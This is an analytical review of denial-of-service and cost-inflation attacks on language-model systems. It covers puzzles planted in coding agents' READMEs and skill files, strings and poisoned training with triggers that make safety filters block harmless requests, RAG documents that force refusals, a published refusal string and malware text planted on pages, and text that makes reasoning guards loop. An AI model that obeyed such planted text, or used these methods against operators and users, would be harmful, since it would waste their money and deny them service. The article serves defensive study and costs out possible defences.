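Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers. Kumar and colleagues planted puzzles in a project's README (the file that introduces it), its source code, and skill files, which contain instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, running Kimi K2.6. The agents wrote small Python programs, such as a blackjack game, and every program passed its tests with or without the attack.

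Skill files had the largest effect, multiplying reasoning tokens by 4.3 for Codex, 2.8 for Claude Code and 12.7 for OpenCode. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17, which its detailed results do not support. The researchers conclude that Claude Code is the more robust agent on average.

That conclusion depends on counting only reasoning tokens. Codex and Claude Code dealt with the puzzle largely in visible output, by writing extra files to solve it, and operators pay for those tokens too. The ranking changes when reasoning and visible output are added together:

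| Agent | Normal total | Puzzle in README | Puzzle in code | Puzzle in skill file | Added by skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,843 | 9,684 | 8,223 | 10,724 | 7,881 |
| Claude Code | 2,720 | 6,783 | 5,567 | 11,167 | 8,447 |
| OpenCode | 904 | 9,119 | 8,667 | 9,564 | 8,660 |

A poisoned skill file added about 8,000 tokens to each agent's work, or 16 to 17 cents per task at $20 per million tokens. Claude Code looks better on the other two files, but its output still doubled. The totals exclude the cost of rereading the extra text at each later step.

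The extra files make the attack easier to discover than it is in a chatbot. A developer who looked through the agent's working directory would find a program for solving a puzzle nobody asked about, but developers may not look, especially when the tests pass.

### The bill for newer models

Prices have risen along with token counts. Kumar and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack and that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, used 3,900. The price of output tokens, which include reasoning, rose about 3.3-fold between the two models, from $15 to $50 per million. Kumar and colleagues put the rise at more than 16-fold, but they start from $3, which was Claude 3.7's price for input.

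| Model | Reasoning tokens under attack | Output price per million | Cost per answer | Cost of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 | $15 | $0.026 | $257 |
| Fable 5 | 3,900 | $50 | $0.195 | $1,950 |

The $50 matches the price Anthropic gave at launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the successor model at $40, so the same 3,900 tokens would cost $0.156 on that model.

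The $0.195 includes reasoning the model would have done without the attack. Claude 3.7 normally used 340 reasoning tokens on these questions, so the attack added 1,370. If Fable 5 also normally needed 340, the attack would add $0.178 per answer, and if it needed 1,500, the attack would add $0.12. For 10,000 answers, that is $1,200 to $1,780. A large company would hardly notice this expense, but a small developer offering a free assistant might.

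The attacker only has to plant the puzzle once. Until somebody removes the text, the operator of every application that reads the page pays for the extra reasoning each time.

### Why the filters found nothing

Kumar and colleagues sent the generic attack through three filters, and none flagged it. The filters were Llama Guard, an open model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe, and detectors from two security companies, Lakera and General Analysis (GA Guard).

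Content filters sort text by kinds of harm, such as violence or help with weapons. A sudoku belongs to none of these categories, so "safe" is the correct label. A prompt injection detector is better suited to catching OverThink, which is an indirect prompt injection. But such detectors are mostly trained on attacks that try to override the model's instructions, extract secrets or produce forbidden content, often with strange strings of characters. A plain English puzzle that still lets the model answer the user's question correctly resembles none of these attacks.

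A classifier's score also doesn't show whether the main model will use 500 tokens or 7,000. Raising the filter's sensitivity would therefore block more harmless pages without necessarily catching the ones that make the model use far more tokens.

A detector built for this attack could do better. Kumar and colleagues concede that the attack is much easier to see in the input than in the output, because a mathematics problem in the middle of an article about Mars is out of place. A classifier trained on that mismatch would have trouble with textbooks, puzzle sites, exam papers and programming tutorials, where laborious problems are normal, and with puzzles that the attacker has fitted to the subject of the page.

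### Cleaning the source first

The other approach is to change the source before the reasoning model reads it. Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on MuSR stories. In relevance filtering, another model, GPT-4o, keeps only the passages relevant to the user's question. In paraphrasing, a model rewrites the whole source to try to break the puzzle while keeping the facts.

| Defence | Attack | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
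|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Relevance filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Relevance filtering | Fitted to the page | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted to the page | 820 | 40% |

These accuracy figures call for caution. It isn't credible that an attack improves a model's answers from 60% to 100%, and every accuracy is a multiple of ten, which suggests a sample of perhaps ten stories. The paper is also inconsistent about accuracy when filtering is used against the fitted attack. Its table gives 30%, but the text first reports a fall from 60% to 40% and then a fall of roughly half, which fits the table. With ten stories, the difference would be one answer. The table also omits a result for the fitted attack without any defence, so readers can't tell how many tokens either defence saved against it.

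The worst outcome clearly came when the filter was used against the generic attack. Reasoning stayed high and every answer was about the puzzle, so an attack that had only cost money now also left the user without an answer. The filter had apparently kept the puzzle and discarded the story, perhaps because the planted text was worded to seem essential to the question.

Paraphrasing worked better than the researchers' summary suggests. They call the defences largely ineffective and the fitted attack's remaining effect substantial, but that effect was 280 tokens, or 1.4 cents even at $50 per million. Against the generic attack, reasoning fell below its normal level. But accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 points from the 60% measured without attack or defence, though the sample may be too small to trust. Paraphrasing a story can easily remove the detail that identifies the murderer.

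Paraphrasing is also expensive, because the model must write out the entire source as new output. A FreshQA question comes with about 7,300 tokens of input. At $4 per million tokens in and $20 out, o1's token counts give these costs:

- A normal request costs about $0.042.
- An attacked request costs about $0.175.
- Paraphrasing the source costs about $0.175 on top of the request itself.

Paraphrasing every page with a model at these prices would cost the operator as much per request as a successful attack. A model at a tenth of the price would cut the cost of paraphrasing to 1.7 cents, which adds about 40% to the cost of a normal request. Even if paraphrasing stopped the attack completely, this cheaper version would save money only if more than about one request in eight fetched a poisoned page. Relevance filtering costs less when it keeps little of the page, and the main model then has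 less to read.

Operators could reasonably apply either defence only to untrusted sources. For example, a company's assistant doesn't need to rewrite the company's own handbook unless outsiders can edit it.

### Watching the reasoning and limiting it

Kumar and colleagues propose two further defences without testing them. One is to monitor the reasoning with a small model or simple rules. The puzzle may be hard to spot in a long web page, but the reasoning shows the model solving it step by step. One published trace even includes a remark that the prompt is strange, but the model still solves the puzzle.

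Detecting OverThink should be easier than the task Miao and colleagues gave their judge, which had to decide whether long reasoning about the user's own problem was excessive. An OverThink monitor only has to detect unrelated reasoning, such as probability calculations in response to a question about Mars. At $0.40 per million tokens, a classifier could read 7,000 tokens of reasoning for about a third of a cent. It has to read them while the model is still generating, however, or the operator will already have paid for the extra reasoning. A monitor that writes out its own analysis would cost more and could also be attacked by the planted text.

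The harder problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full reasoning from customers, partly to stop competitors from training on it. The application's operator, who pays for the extra tokens, therefore can't run the monitor. The provider can, but it earns money on every extra token. Operators can still compare token counts and stop fetching a web page if questions about it suddenly take ten times as much reasoning as questions about other pages.

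The other proposal is to limit reasoning in advance. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) lists several general methods for this, including fixed budgets, stopping rules that adapt to the problem, and training models to reason more concisely. OpenAI's interface also lets developers choose a level of effort. Kumar and colleagues attacked o1 at each level:

| Effort | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Added |
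|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 4,590 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 6,560 |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 9,370 |

Setting the model's reasoning effort to low halves the damage compared with high effort but doesn't prevent it, because the setting influences how long the model reasons without imposing a limit.

Whoever sets the reasoning effort level has to base it on input the attacker can't change. If software estimates difficulty from the question and the retrieved page together, a puzzle on the page can make the request look hard and raise the effort level. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest estimating difficulty from trusted input, such as the user's question alone.

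The drawback of this safeguard is that a question is often a poor guide to the work it requires. FreshQA questions average 11.6 tokens and MuSR questions 15.3, yet o1 normally reasons for 570 tokens on the first and as many as 1,300 on the murder mysteries. "Who is the murderer?" is equally short whether the story has two suspects or ten. An operator who sets effort from the question alone will either give too little to some users with difficult documents or give everyone so much that an attacker can still trigger extra reasoning.

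A hard limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens, at $50 per million, would cap the reasoning cost of each answer at 10 cents. But a model that starts with the puzzle may reach the limit before it gets to the user's question, and the operator then pays for an empty reply. The application could retry once with a different source, which would restore the answer in many cases and at most double the maximum reasoning cost.

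## False alarms used to block legitimate users

An attacker who can trigger a safety filter's false positives at will can deny people service without making the model write anything extra, and a blocked request may even cost the operator less than a normal one. The filters in the OverThink tests let the attack through because it contained nothing harmful, whereas the attacks below work by making the filter block legitimate requests.

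### Thirty characters that block a request

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who want someone else's requests refused. The victim uses an application that combines each question with a prompt template, a stored block of standard text, before sending it to the model. The study considers four attacks, which need different kinds of access:

| Attack | Access to the victim's requests | Access to the model or filter |
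|---|---|---|
| White-box insertion | Can add text | Has a copy of the filter's weights |
| Black-box insertion | Can add text | Can send queries and read the replies |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | None | Can supply training examples |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor | Can add a trigger phrase | Can supply training examples |

In the two insertion attacks, the attacker searches for a short string that makes the filter reject any harmless question it is added to. The test questions covered general knowledge, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. With access to Llama Guard 3's weights, the search found strings that averaged 30 characters, contained no special symbols, and blocked 97.4% of requests when placed at the end.

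These strings were mostly nonsense but tended to keep an alarming word or two. Banning a list of such words lengthened the strings to 49 characters and left the success rate at 97.6%. Short questions were easier to block than long ones, presumably because the added string made up more of the text.

Across the study's seven settings, the attack blocked an average of 76% of requests on the original Llama Guard, 90% on the second version and 93% on the third. Zhang, Xiong and Mao conclude that the developers paid too little attention to induced false positives. The newer versions were more vulnerable mainly when the string was at the start or in a random place. With the string at the end, the attack already blocked 96% of requests on the original version.

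The attack was much weaker against OpenAI's chat models, whose weights the attacker cannot see:

| Target | String at the end | At the start | In a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, with its weights | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, queries only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, queries only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o, queries only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Strings found by attacking Llama Guard 3 also mostly failed on GPT-4o, where they blocked 0.7% of requests. The researchers credit GPT-4o's resistance to its reasoning, but GPT-4o doesn't write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The models' different tasks seem a better explanation. Llama Guard has to label a request unsafe if any part of it is unsafe, whereas a chat model can answer the question and ignore the nonsense string next to it.

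According to the study's introduction, 20 poisoned examples made ChatGPT refuse 78% of user requests. That figure is for GPT-3.5 and covers only requests that contained the attacker's trigger, an innocuous sentence. The attacker therefore had to poison the training data and add text to the victim's requests. Without a trigger, ten poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of requests. GPT-4o refused 12.5% with the trigger and 2.3% without it.

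Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested two existing defences against white-box insertion. Random perturbation alters parts of the request to try to break the inserted string. Resilient optimisation adds protective text, found by a separate search, to counteract the string. At best, these defences cut the attack's success rate to about 40%. They also made the filter less accurate for users who were not under attack. It caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

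Suppose the undefended filter blocks 98% of attacked requests and almost none of the others. A defence that changes those rates to 40% and 10% reduces the number of harmless requests blocked only if at least about one request in seven carries the attack. That would be a heavy attack, and the defended filter would still miss most of the misuse it is meant to stop.

### What else the same attacker could do

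Someone who can edit a victim's prompt template can already stop the service without a string crafted to trigger false alarms. They could delete the access key, send requests to an address that doesn't respond, or tell the model to answer every question with an apology. The case study covers AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models, and cites 46 vulnerabilities listed for it in a public database, mostly involving improper access to files. An attacker who gains access through one of these can probably do far more than cause refusals.

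The researchers answer that this attack is stealthier than cutting the connection, which would look like a fault. Users may take a refusal for the provider's policy and complain to the wrong company. This would delay discovery, but a user whose every request fails will eventually look for the cause, and the researchers say that inspecting the local files removes the threat. They didn't measure how long the attack would go unnoticed. Poisoning has the same weakness as a threat, since anyone who can choose a model's training examples can also teach it wrong answers, which are harder to spot than refusals.

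Two of their other scenarios need less access, because the attacker only has to write text that ends up in the prompt. A user may copy a malicious template from an online article, or an agent may add a stranger's file to its prompt.

### Documents that make a retrieval system refuse

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) routinely gives attackers this opportunity. A RAG system stores a large collection of documents, finds the few most similar to a user's question, and puts them in the model's prompt. The collection may include web pages, customer reviews or support tickets, which strangers can write.

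Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, tested whether one planted document could stop a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system from answering a chosen question. The attacker knows the question's wording, can query the system, and can edit only the planted document. In the main tests, the system retrieved five documents, so the model normally still had four genuine ones. The researchers tested six open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO.

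The team compared three kinds of document. Gibberish strings found by automated search blocked 28 to 73% of questions, depending on the model and collection. A plain instruction to refuse reached 90% on some models but only 6% in one test on Mistral. Natural-sounding passages written by GPT-4 blocked fewer questions than the gibberish strings in nearly every test.

The system retrieved the searched documents for their target question more than 97% of the time and never for another question. A restaurant could therefore suppress answers about its hygiene record while the system answered every other question normally, and an operator who watched only the overall refusal rate would not notice the attack. Readers also can't fact-check a refusal as they could a false answer.

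The searched version is less practical than these rates suggest. The search averaged 160 rounds with 32 variants in each, or about 5,000 edits and queries to block a single question. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that many real attackers would be limited to far fewer queries. Attackers also could not easily run the search on a different model, because documents made for one model blocked at most 19% of questions on another small model and 13% on larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In direct attacks on commercial models, the team tried ten questions per model and blocked three on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o.

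MutedRAG needs no such search. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted documents that contain an openly dangerous request and direct the model's attention to it, so that the model refuses that request instead of answering the user's question. The attacker must anticipate the questions but needs no access to the model and cannot see the rest of the collection. With one planted document per question, these were the shares blocked on four of the eight models:

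| Collection | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | GPT-4 | Unanswered without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 97% | 95% | 91% | 79% | 43% |
| Natural Questions | 69% | 69% | 52% | 25% | 13% |
| MS-MARCO | 58% | 45% | 48% | 25% | 13% |

The last column gives the share of questions that the researchers excluded because the system couldn't answer them even without an attack. HotpotQA stands out both in this column and in the attack results. Its questions require combining facts from several documents, and a system that already fails to answer 43% of them may be easier to block on the rest. Across all eight models, the attack blocked more than 60% of questions in 12 of the 24 tests, eight of them on HotpotQA.

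Suo and colleagues attribute the effect to safety guardrails, but they count "I don't know" as a success along with refusals on safety grounds. Their planted text also includes an instruction to ignore the original question, which is itself a prompt injection. They compared MutedRAG with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, which they limited to one planted document per question instead of the usual five. PoisonedRAG blocked 1.6% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-4, compared with 79% for MutedRAG. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dangerous content from that of the instruction to ignore the question. In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, a simple instruction to claim a lack of information often worked better than one to refuse for safety reasons, by 89% to 48% on one model. Safety training may well add to the effect of MutedRAG, but these older models could be kept from answering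 without it.

One document can also reportedly block several questions when the attacker knows how the retrieval software works. The reported results imply that each document reached about five target questions on HotpotQA, but only 1.4 on Natural Questions and 1.0 on MS-MARCO. To block questions on many subjects, an attacker would usually need to plant nearly one document per question.

### Defending the collection

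The two studies tested several of the same defences, with very different results:

| Defence | Searched gibberish | Planted dangerous request | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove improbable text | Separates it well | Separates it fairly well | May remove odd but genuine documents |
| Reword the question | Blocks fall to 2–16% | No help (95% becomes 97%) | 5–14% of questions lose their answer |
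| Retrieve more documents | Blocks fall from 60% to 51% on one model, 72% to 26% on another | Blocks increase | Longer and more expensive prompts |
| Reword every document | Blocks fall below 10% | Not tested | Expensive, and may lose facts |
| Train the model to ignore instructions in documents (SecAlign) | Blocks fall to 5–20% | Not tested | May ignore genuine instructions |

Rewording the question stops a string found by search from working, because the string depends on the exact prompt around it, but a dangerous request remains dangerous whatever the user asks. Retrieving more documents dilutes a single planted one, but Suo and colleagues had planted thousands, so a longer list could well have contained more of them. They also tried deleting exact duplicates, which had no effect because each planted document was unique.

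Rewording has drawbacks even without an attack. The losses in the table were partly offset by the 6 to 10% of questions that gained an answer, but those gains went to different users. In one example, the rewording software translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and the model then answered about Passover. Each rewording also requires an extra call to a model, which can take several seconds.

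Neither study tested the cheapest defence against MutedRAG, which is to run a classifier over each document when it enters the collection. HotpotQA has 5.2 million texts. If they average 100 tokens, scanning them all once at $0.40 per million tokens would cost about $210. The classifier would have a good chance of catching openly dangerous requests, but not of catching a plain instruction to say "I don't know".

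At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier would remove about 26,000 genuine documents. Articles about wars, poisons, crime and computer security would be the most likely to be removed, so people who ask about those subjects would get worse answers. An operator could instead keep the flagged documents but show them only to human readers, or retry a refused question without them.

Unlike someone who can edit a template, an attacker who can only plant a document has no simpler way to disrupt the assistant than jamming it. A stranger who can add a review to a site, for example, can't delete the other reviews, change the assistant's settings or cut its connection. They could try to plant a false answer instead, but somebody might notice that it was false.

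### A published string that made Claude refuse

In 2025, *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, listed a fixed string that made the interface return a refusal, so for a time attackers didn't need to find text that would trigger Claude's filters. The string was there so that developers could test whether their software coped when Anthropic's classifiers stopped an answer partway through without explanation.

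According to the same page, refusals would continue until the application removed or changed the turn that triggered them. Software that saves a conversation and resends it with each new message could therefore stay blocked long after the string first appeared.

People soon put the string where Claude would read it. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr reports adding it to every page of a blog in response to a flood of machine-written spam. When asked about a page that contained it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 paused the chat with a notice that its safety filters had flagged the conversation. The change took time to work because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again. Aphyr owned the site and wanted to keep Claude out, but the string also blocked readers who asked Claude for a summary.

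*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes another case, in which someone who owned neither the page nor the agent put the string on the talk page of a Wikipedia account used by an automated agent. Every scheduled run that fetched the page then failed. This is a single account from the affected side, but the mechanism matches Anthropic's documentation. One such edit would make an agent that reads the page every hour fail 24 times a day.

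Frichette notes in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that if a company uses Claude to check its users' conversations for rule-breaking, a user could stop the check by putting the string in their own conversation. The refusal also revealed that the application ran on Claude, which would help someone planning a different attack.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists it. Disabling the string removed the easiest way to trigger a refusal, but the classifiers still stop an answer when they flag its content. The refused turn must still be removed before the conversation can continue. Anthropic now advises developers to retry refused requests on another model.

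According to the newer documentation, a refusal returns the same success status code as an ordinary answer, and a refused item in a batch counts as succeeded. An operator who monitors only error rates will not notice that users are being refused. Refusals therefore need their own counter, preferably broken down by the page or file involved.

### Malware that makes its scanner refuse

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a June 2026 sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Many development teams have a language model inspect new packages. The sample began with text made to resemble classified documents about weapons, which was meant to make the model refuse to inspect the package. The usual disguised malicious code followed. According to the analysis quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text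 in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), the text was in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program.

Cohen gave the same file to several assistants. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup he tried. Gemini's blocked it through the developer interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the partial answer showed that the model had begun to identify the malware before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

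This is one company's test of one file, and vendors often adjust their filters. It is still useful evidence about 2026 systems, because the newest dedicated filter in the study by Zhang, Xiong and Mao was Llama Guard 3, from 2024. The test shows that text a stranger placed in a file could still stop a leading commercial model from doing legitimate work, without anyone searching for a special string.

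The damage depends on how the scanning software treats a missing verdict. If it fails open and counts "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware gets through. If it fails closed and rejects the package, anyone who can add a paragraph to a legitimate package can stop others from installing it.

Cohen recommends treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to conventional analysis, an isolated test machine or a person. Conventional analysis works well here because the package claimed to contain only type definitions but ran a program on installation, which is suspicious whatever text accompanies it. The planted text is also a warning sign. Human review is the weak point because an attacker can overload it with harmless packages that carry the same text. If each takes 15 minutes to check, 200 of them would take a reviewer 50 hours.

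### What a lower threshold costs

Operators who lower a classifier's blocking threshold to catch more harmful requests also make induced false alarms easier, and a small model shows by how much. Suppose the filter blocks a request when its score reaches a threshold t, and the attacker's text raises the score of any harmless request by d. Then:

false-positive rate under attack at threshold t = ordinary false-positive rate at threshold t − d

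For example, let the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests a bell curve centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker's text adds 2 points, the rates are:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 84.1% | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 93.3% | 0.6% | 30.9% |
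| 2.0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 6.7% | 69.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 raises the false positive rate on ordinary traffic by about two percentage points, which an operator might accept in exchange for catching nearly all harmful requests. But it also raises the attacker's success rate by 34 points. Tests on ordinary traffic would not reveal this increase, so operators also need to measure false positives on harmless requests that contain hostile text.

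Real models offer only weak support for this trade-off. Shafran and colleagues compared three models on a benchmark called DecodingTrust. Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy and least toxic, and it was also the easiest to jam, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. On Llama-2-7B, documents designed to trigger a safety refusal blocked an average of 67% of questions, and those designed to make the model say it didn't know the answer blocked 61%. On Mistral, the figures were 36% and 40%. If caution about harm were the main reason Llama was easy to jam, the difference between its two figures should be larger.

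In the model, if the attacker's text adds 4 points to a harmless request's score, the request scores the same as a harmful one, and the filter blocks it as often as it blocks real misuse. An openly dangerous request planted in a document may add that much. The filter is right that the text is dangerous, but the user who loses the answer didn't write it. Better training could teach a filter to ignore nonsense strings, but no threshold can separate a dangerous request written by the user from the same words written by someone else.

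The software around the filter can separate the user's text from retrieved pages because it tracks where each came from. It can score each source separately and drop a flagged page without refusing the question. At $0.40 per million tokens, classifying five pages of 1,000 tokens each costs $0.002, whether they are scored together or separately. However, separate scoring misses harm that appears only when the parts are combined. A user could exploit this by putting half of a dangerous request in the question and the other half in an uploaded file.

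## Reasoning guards as the target of the attack

A filter that scores each source separately misses harm that appears only when sources are combined, and agents produce many such cases. Whether an agent should run a command depends on what the user asked for, what the agent has read and what it has already done. Operators therefore show all of this to a reasoning guard, which writes out an analysis before giving a verdict. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can tie up the guard by planting text in a page or file that prolongs its analysis. The agent can't act without a verdict, so it has to wait.

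### A check before every action

The guard runs before every action, so a task of 20 actions gives the attacker 20 chances to cause a delay. It also reads text written by strangers, since it can hardly check whether a web page has misled the agent without reading the page. A safety analysis also has no natural length, because there is always another risk or another interpretation of the evidence to consider.

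Guards add noticeable delay even without an attack. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a guard that gives a verdict and a short reason, and reports its speed over 277 agent steps. The agent, running GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. The guard wrote 78 tokens on average and added 1.57 seconds, while Llama Guard 3 wrote 3 tokens and added 0.15 seconds. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares a range of defences and finds that delay and energy use rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens a defence writes.

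A longer analysis does not slow the whole task by the same factor, because the agent's own work takes as long as before. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for stages that run one after another:

slowdown of the whole task = 1 + f (A − 1)

Here f is the guard's share of the normal time, and A is the factor by which the attack lengthens the guard's time. For the SAFETY SENTRY guard, f is about 0.30. If an attack made its checks take 25 times as long, each step would take 43 seconds instead of 5.3, and the task would take 8 times as long. Llama Guard 3 has an f of 0.04, so the same increase would almost double the task's time.

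The delay a guard adds can be a hazard when the agent is a robot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that a guard that intervenes before every action may reduce how often the robot can adjust its actions.

### Eight guard models

Zhou and colleagues developed their planted text on TS-Guard-8B, an open guard model whose full output they could read, then used it unchanged on seven other models. They mention eight additional models in their introduction, but their results cover eight in total, including TS-Guard-8B. The agent situations came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo covers tool-using agents that encounter hostile instructions, ASB covers a range of safety risks, and AgentHarm consists of openly harmful tasks.

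They tested two versions of the attack, which gives 48 combinations of model, benchmark and version. The guard's analysis grew by a factor of 13 to 63, compared with its analysis of a harmless input of the same length. These are the results for the first version on AgentDojo, assuming four characters per token:

| Guard model | Normal analysis (characters) | Under attack (characters) | Factor | Tokens added | Fell into a loop |
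|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,360 | 80,800 | 59 | 19,900 | Yes |
| TS-Guard-8B | 950 | 43,000 | 45 | 10,500 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,240 | 62,000 | 28 | 14,900 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,430 | 36,100 | 25 | 8,700 | No |
| GLM-4.7 | 1,610 | 38,600 | 24 | 9,300 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20,900 | 482,300 | 23 | 115,400 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,310 | 28,900 | 22 | 6,900 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 690 | 14,100 | 21 | 3,400 | No |

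As with attacks on ordinary models, the factor by which an attack lengthens a model's analysis is a poor guide to how many tokens it adds. Qwen3.5-9B has one of the lower factors because its normal analysis is already very long, yet the attack added more tokens to it than to the other seven models combined.

In 20 of the 48 combinations, the guard fell into a loop, which Zhou and colleagues define as more than ten repetitions. Only an output cap ended these analyses, so their factors partly depend on where the cap was set. The factors for combinations without a loop are better evidence of the planted text's own effect, and they are still large. GPT-4o mini never looped but wrote 17 to 24 times its normal length.

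Earlier cost-inflation attacks barely affected a guard running on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhou and colleagues tried six, including Engorgio, OverThink and ThinkTrap, and the longest analysis was 1.2 times the normal length. They attribute this to the guard's instructions, which confine it to judging the agent's action, so it would inspect a sudoku in a web page without trying to solve it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older attacks. It used a single guard, and two of the six attacks were only partly reproduced because their code was unavailable. Claude's weights are also closed, so any Engorgio text must have come from another model. Still, these handicaps probably don't explain the whole difference between 1.2 and 28. A guard that ignores puzzles may still be vulnerable to an attack aimed at its own work.

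### How long the agents waited

The second half of the study put guards into four working agent systems. The averages are far below the figure of 148 in the paper's abstract:

| Agent system | Guard | Average factor | Highest factor | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (coding) | The agent's own model, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 36.3 | Tokens |
| LangGraph (several agents) | Qwen3.5-Flash | 8.0 | 148.2 | Time |
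| BrowserGym (web shopping) | WebGuard on GPT-4o mini | 27.6 | 131 | Time |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | ShieldAgent | 14.4 | Not given | Time |

The factor of 148 comes from a single check, which took 730.8 seconds instead of about 5. In LangGraph, token use rose an average of 12.3-fold for healthcare tasks but only 1.3-fold for legal ones, where the largest increase was 2.8-fold. Most of the damage therefore came from a minority of very long checks.

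In Zhou and colleagues' data, the longest web-shopping time, 1,310.8 seconds, covers all 15 steps of a checkout task. That is about 87 seconds per step, which is far too slow for a shopping assistant. Zhou and colleagues mistakenly describe the total as a single check that took 21 minutes when it should take 10 seconds.

The most striking result for users involves OpenHands, a coding agent that asks its own model to rate the risk of each action. Text planted in a project's README stays in the model's history for the rest of the session. Zhou and colleagues report that guard time on a typical task rose from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes.

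The 59-minute figure appears to be calculated. A task of 15 actions at 9.2 seconds each takes 138 seconds, and multiplying by 25.9 gives 59.6 minutes. But 25.9 is the average increase in reasoning tokens, and the model normally wrote only 84 of those per action. Those 84 tokens are unlikely to have taken the whole 9.2 seconds, since the model also had to read the history and write the action, and neither necessarily takes longer under attack.

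Estimating the delay from token counts gives a much shorter one. The attack adds about 2,090 tokens per action, which take 21 seconds to write at 100 tokens a second. The whole task then takes about seven and a half minutes, or 13 minutes at 50 tokens a second. A developer would notice a task that took 13 minutes instead of two, but this is a much smaller failure than an hour's delay. The sample may also be very small, because the text describes 20 programming tasks while the table of results counts three for each place where the researchers planted text.

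Longer analysis also led the guard to rate actions as riskier. Without the attack, it rated no action as high-risk. With text planted in the README or a configuration file, it rated harmless actions as medium- or high-risk, which could block them even if the developer was willing to wait. As with OverThink, the planted text keeps working until somebody removes it.

### One guard for several agents

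Systems with several agents often send all their checks to one guard, so a long analysis delays even agents that never read the planted text. Zhou and colleagues tested this in LangGraph with four agents and a guard that handled one check at a time. When one agent passed on planted text, the system's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the agents that had not read it waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

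A factor much smaller than 148 is enough to slow the other agents. Suppose each of the four agents needs one 5-second check per round, so the guard finishes a round in 20 seconds. If one agent's check takes 50 seconds instead, the round takes 65 seconds, and the other three agents work at less than a third of their former speed. The measured loss was smaller, presumably because real agents spend much of their time on work that needs no check.

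The result depends heavily on the guard handling checks one at a time. On a server with continuous batching, the delay would spread only once the hardware ran short of memory or computing time. The study didn't test such a server, so the 23.3% figure comes from one small system and can't be used as an estimate for a large provider.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the agents are arranged. When one agent hands a poisoned document to three specialists, the guard checks it three times. In a pipeline of four agents with a check between each pair, the delays add up, and a block at any point stops the whole task.

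Even fast guards have limited capacity. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for production use that accepts at most 4,096 tokens of context. On a single chip, 90% of its checks stayed under the 100-millisecond target at every load tested, but the slowest 1% exceeded it at 30 checks a second. If some checks took longer, the guard would exceed the target at a lower request rate.

### When no verdict arrives in time

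Operators can limit the wait for a verdict with a timeout, but if the guard times out, a system that fails open lets the agent's actions proceed without review, and one that fails closed lets the attacker block them.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of failing closed on ten shopping tasks, in a test shop where the guard reviewed each browser action:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Guard time per step |
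|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds |
| Attack, no timeout | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds |
| Attack, 30-second timeout, fail closed | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds |

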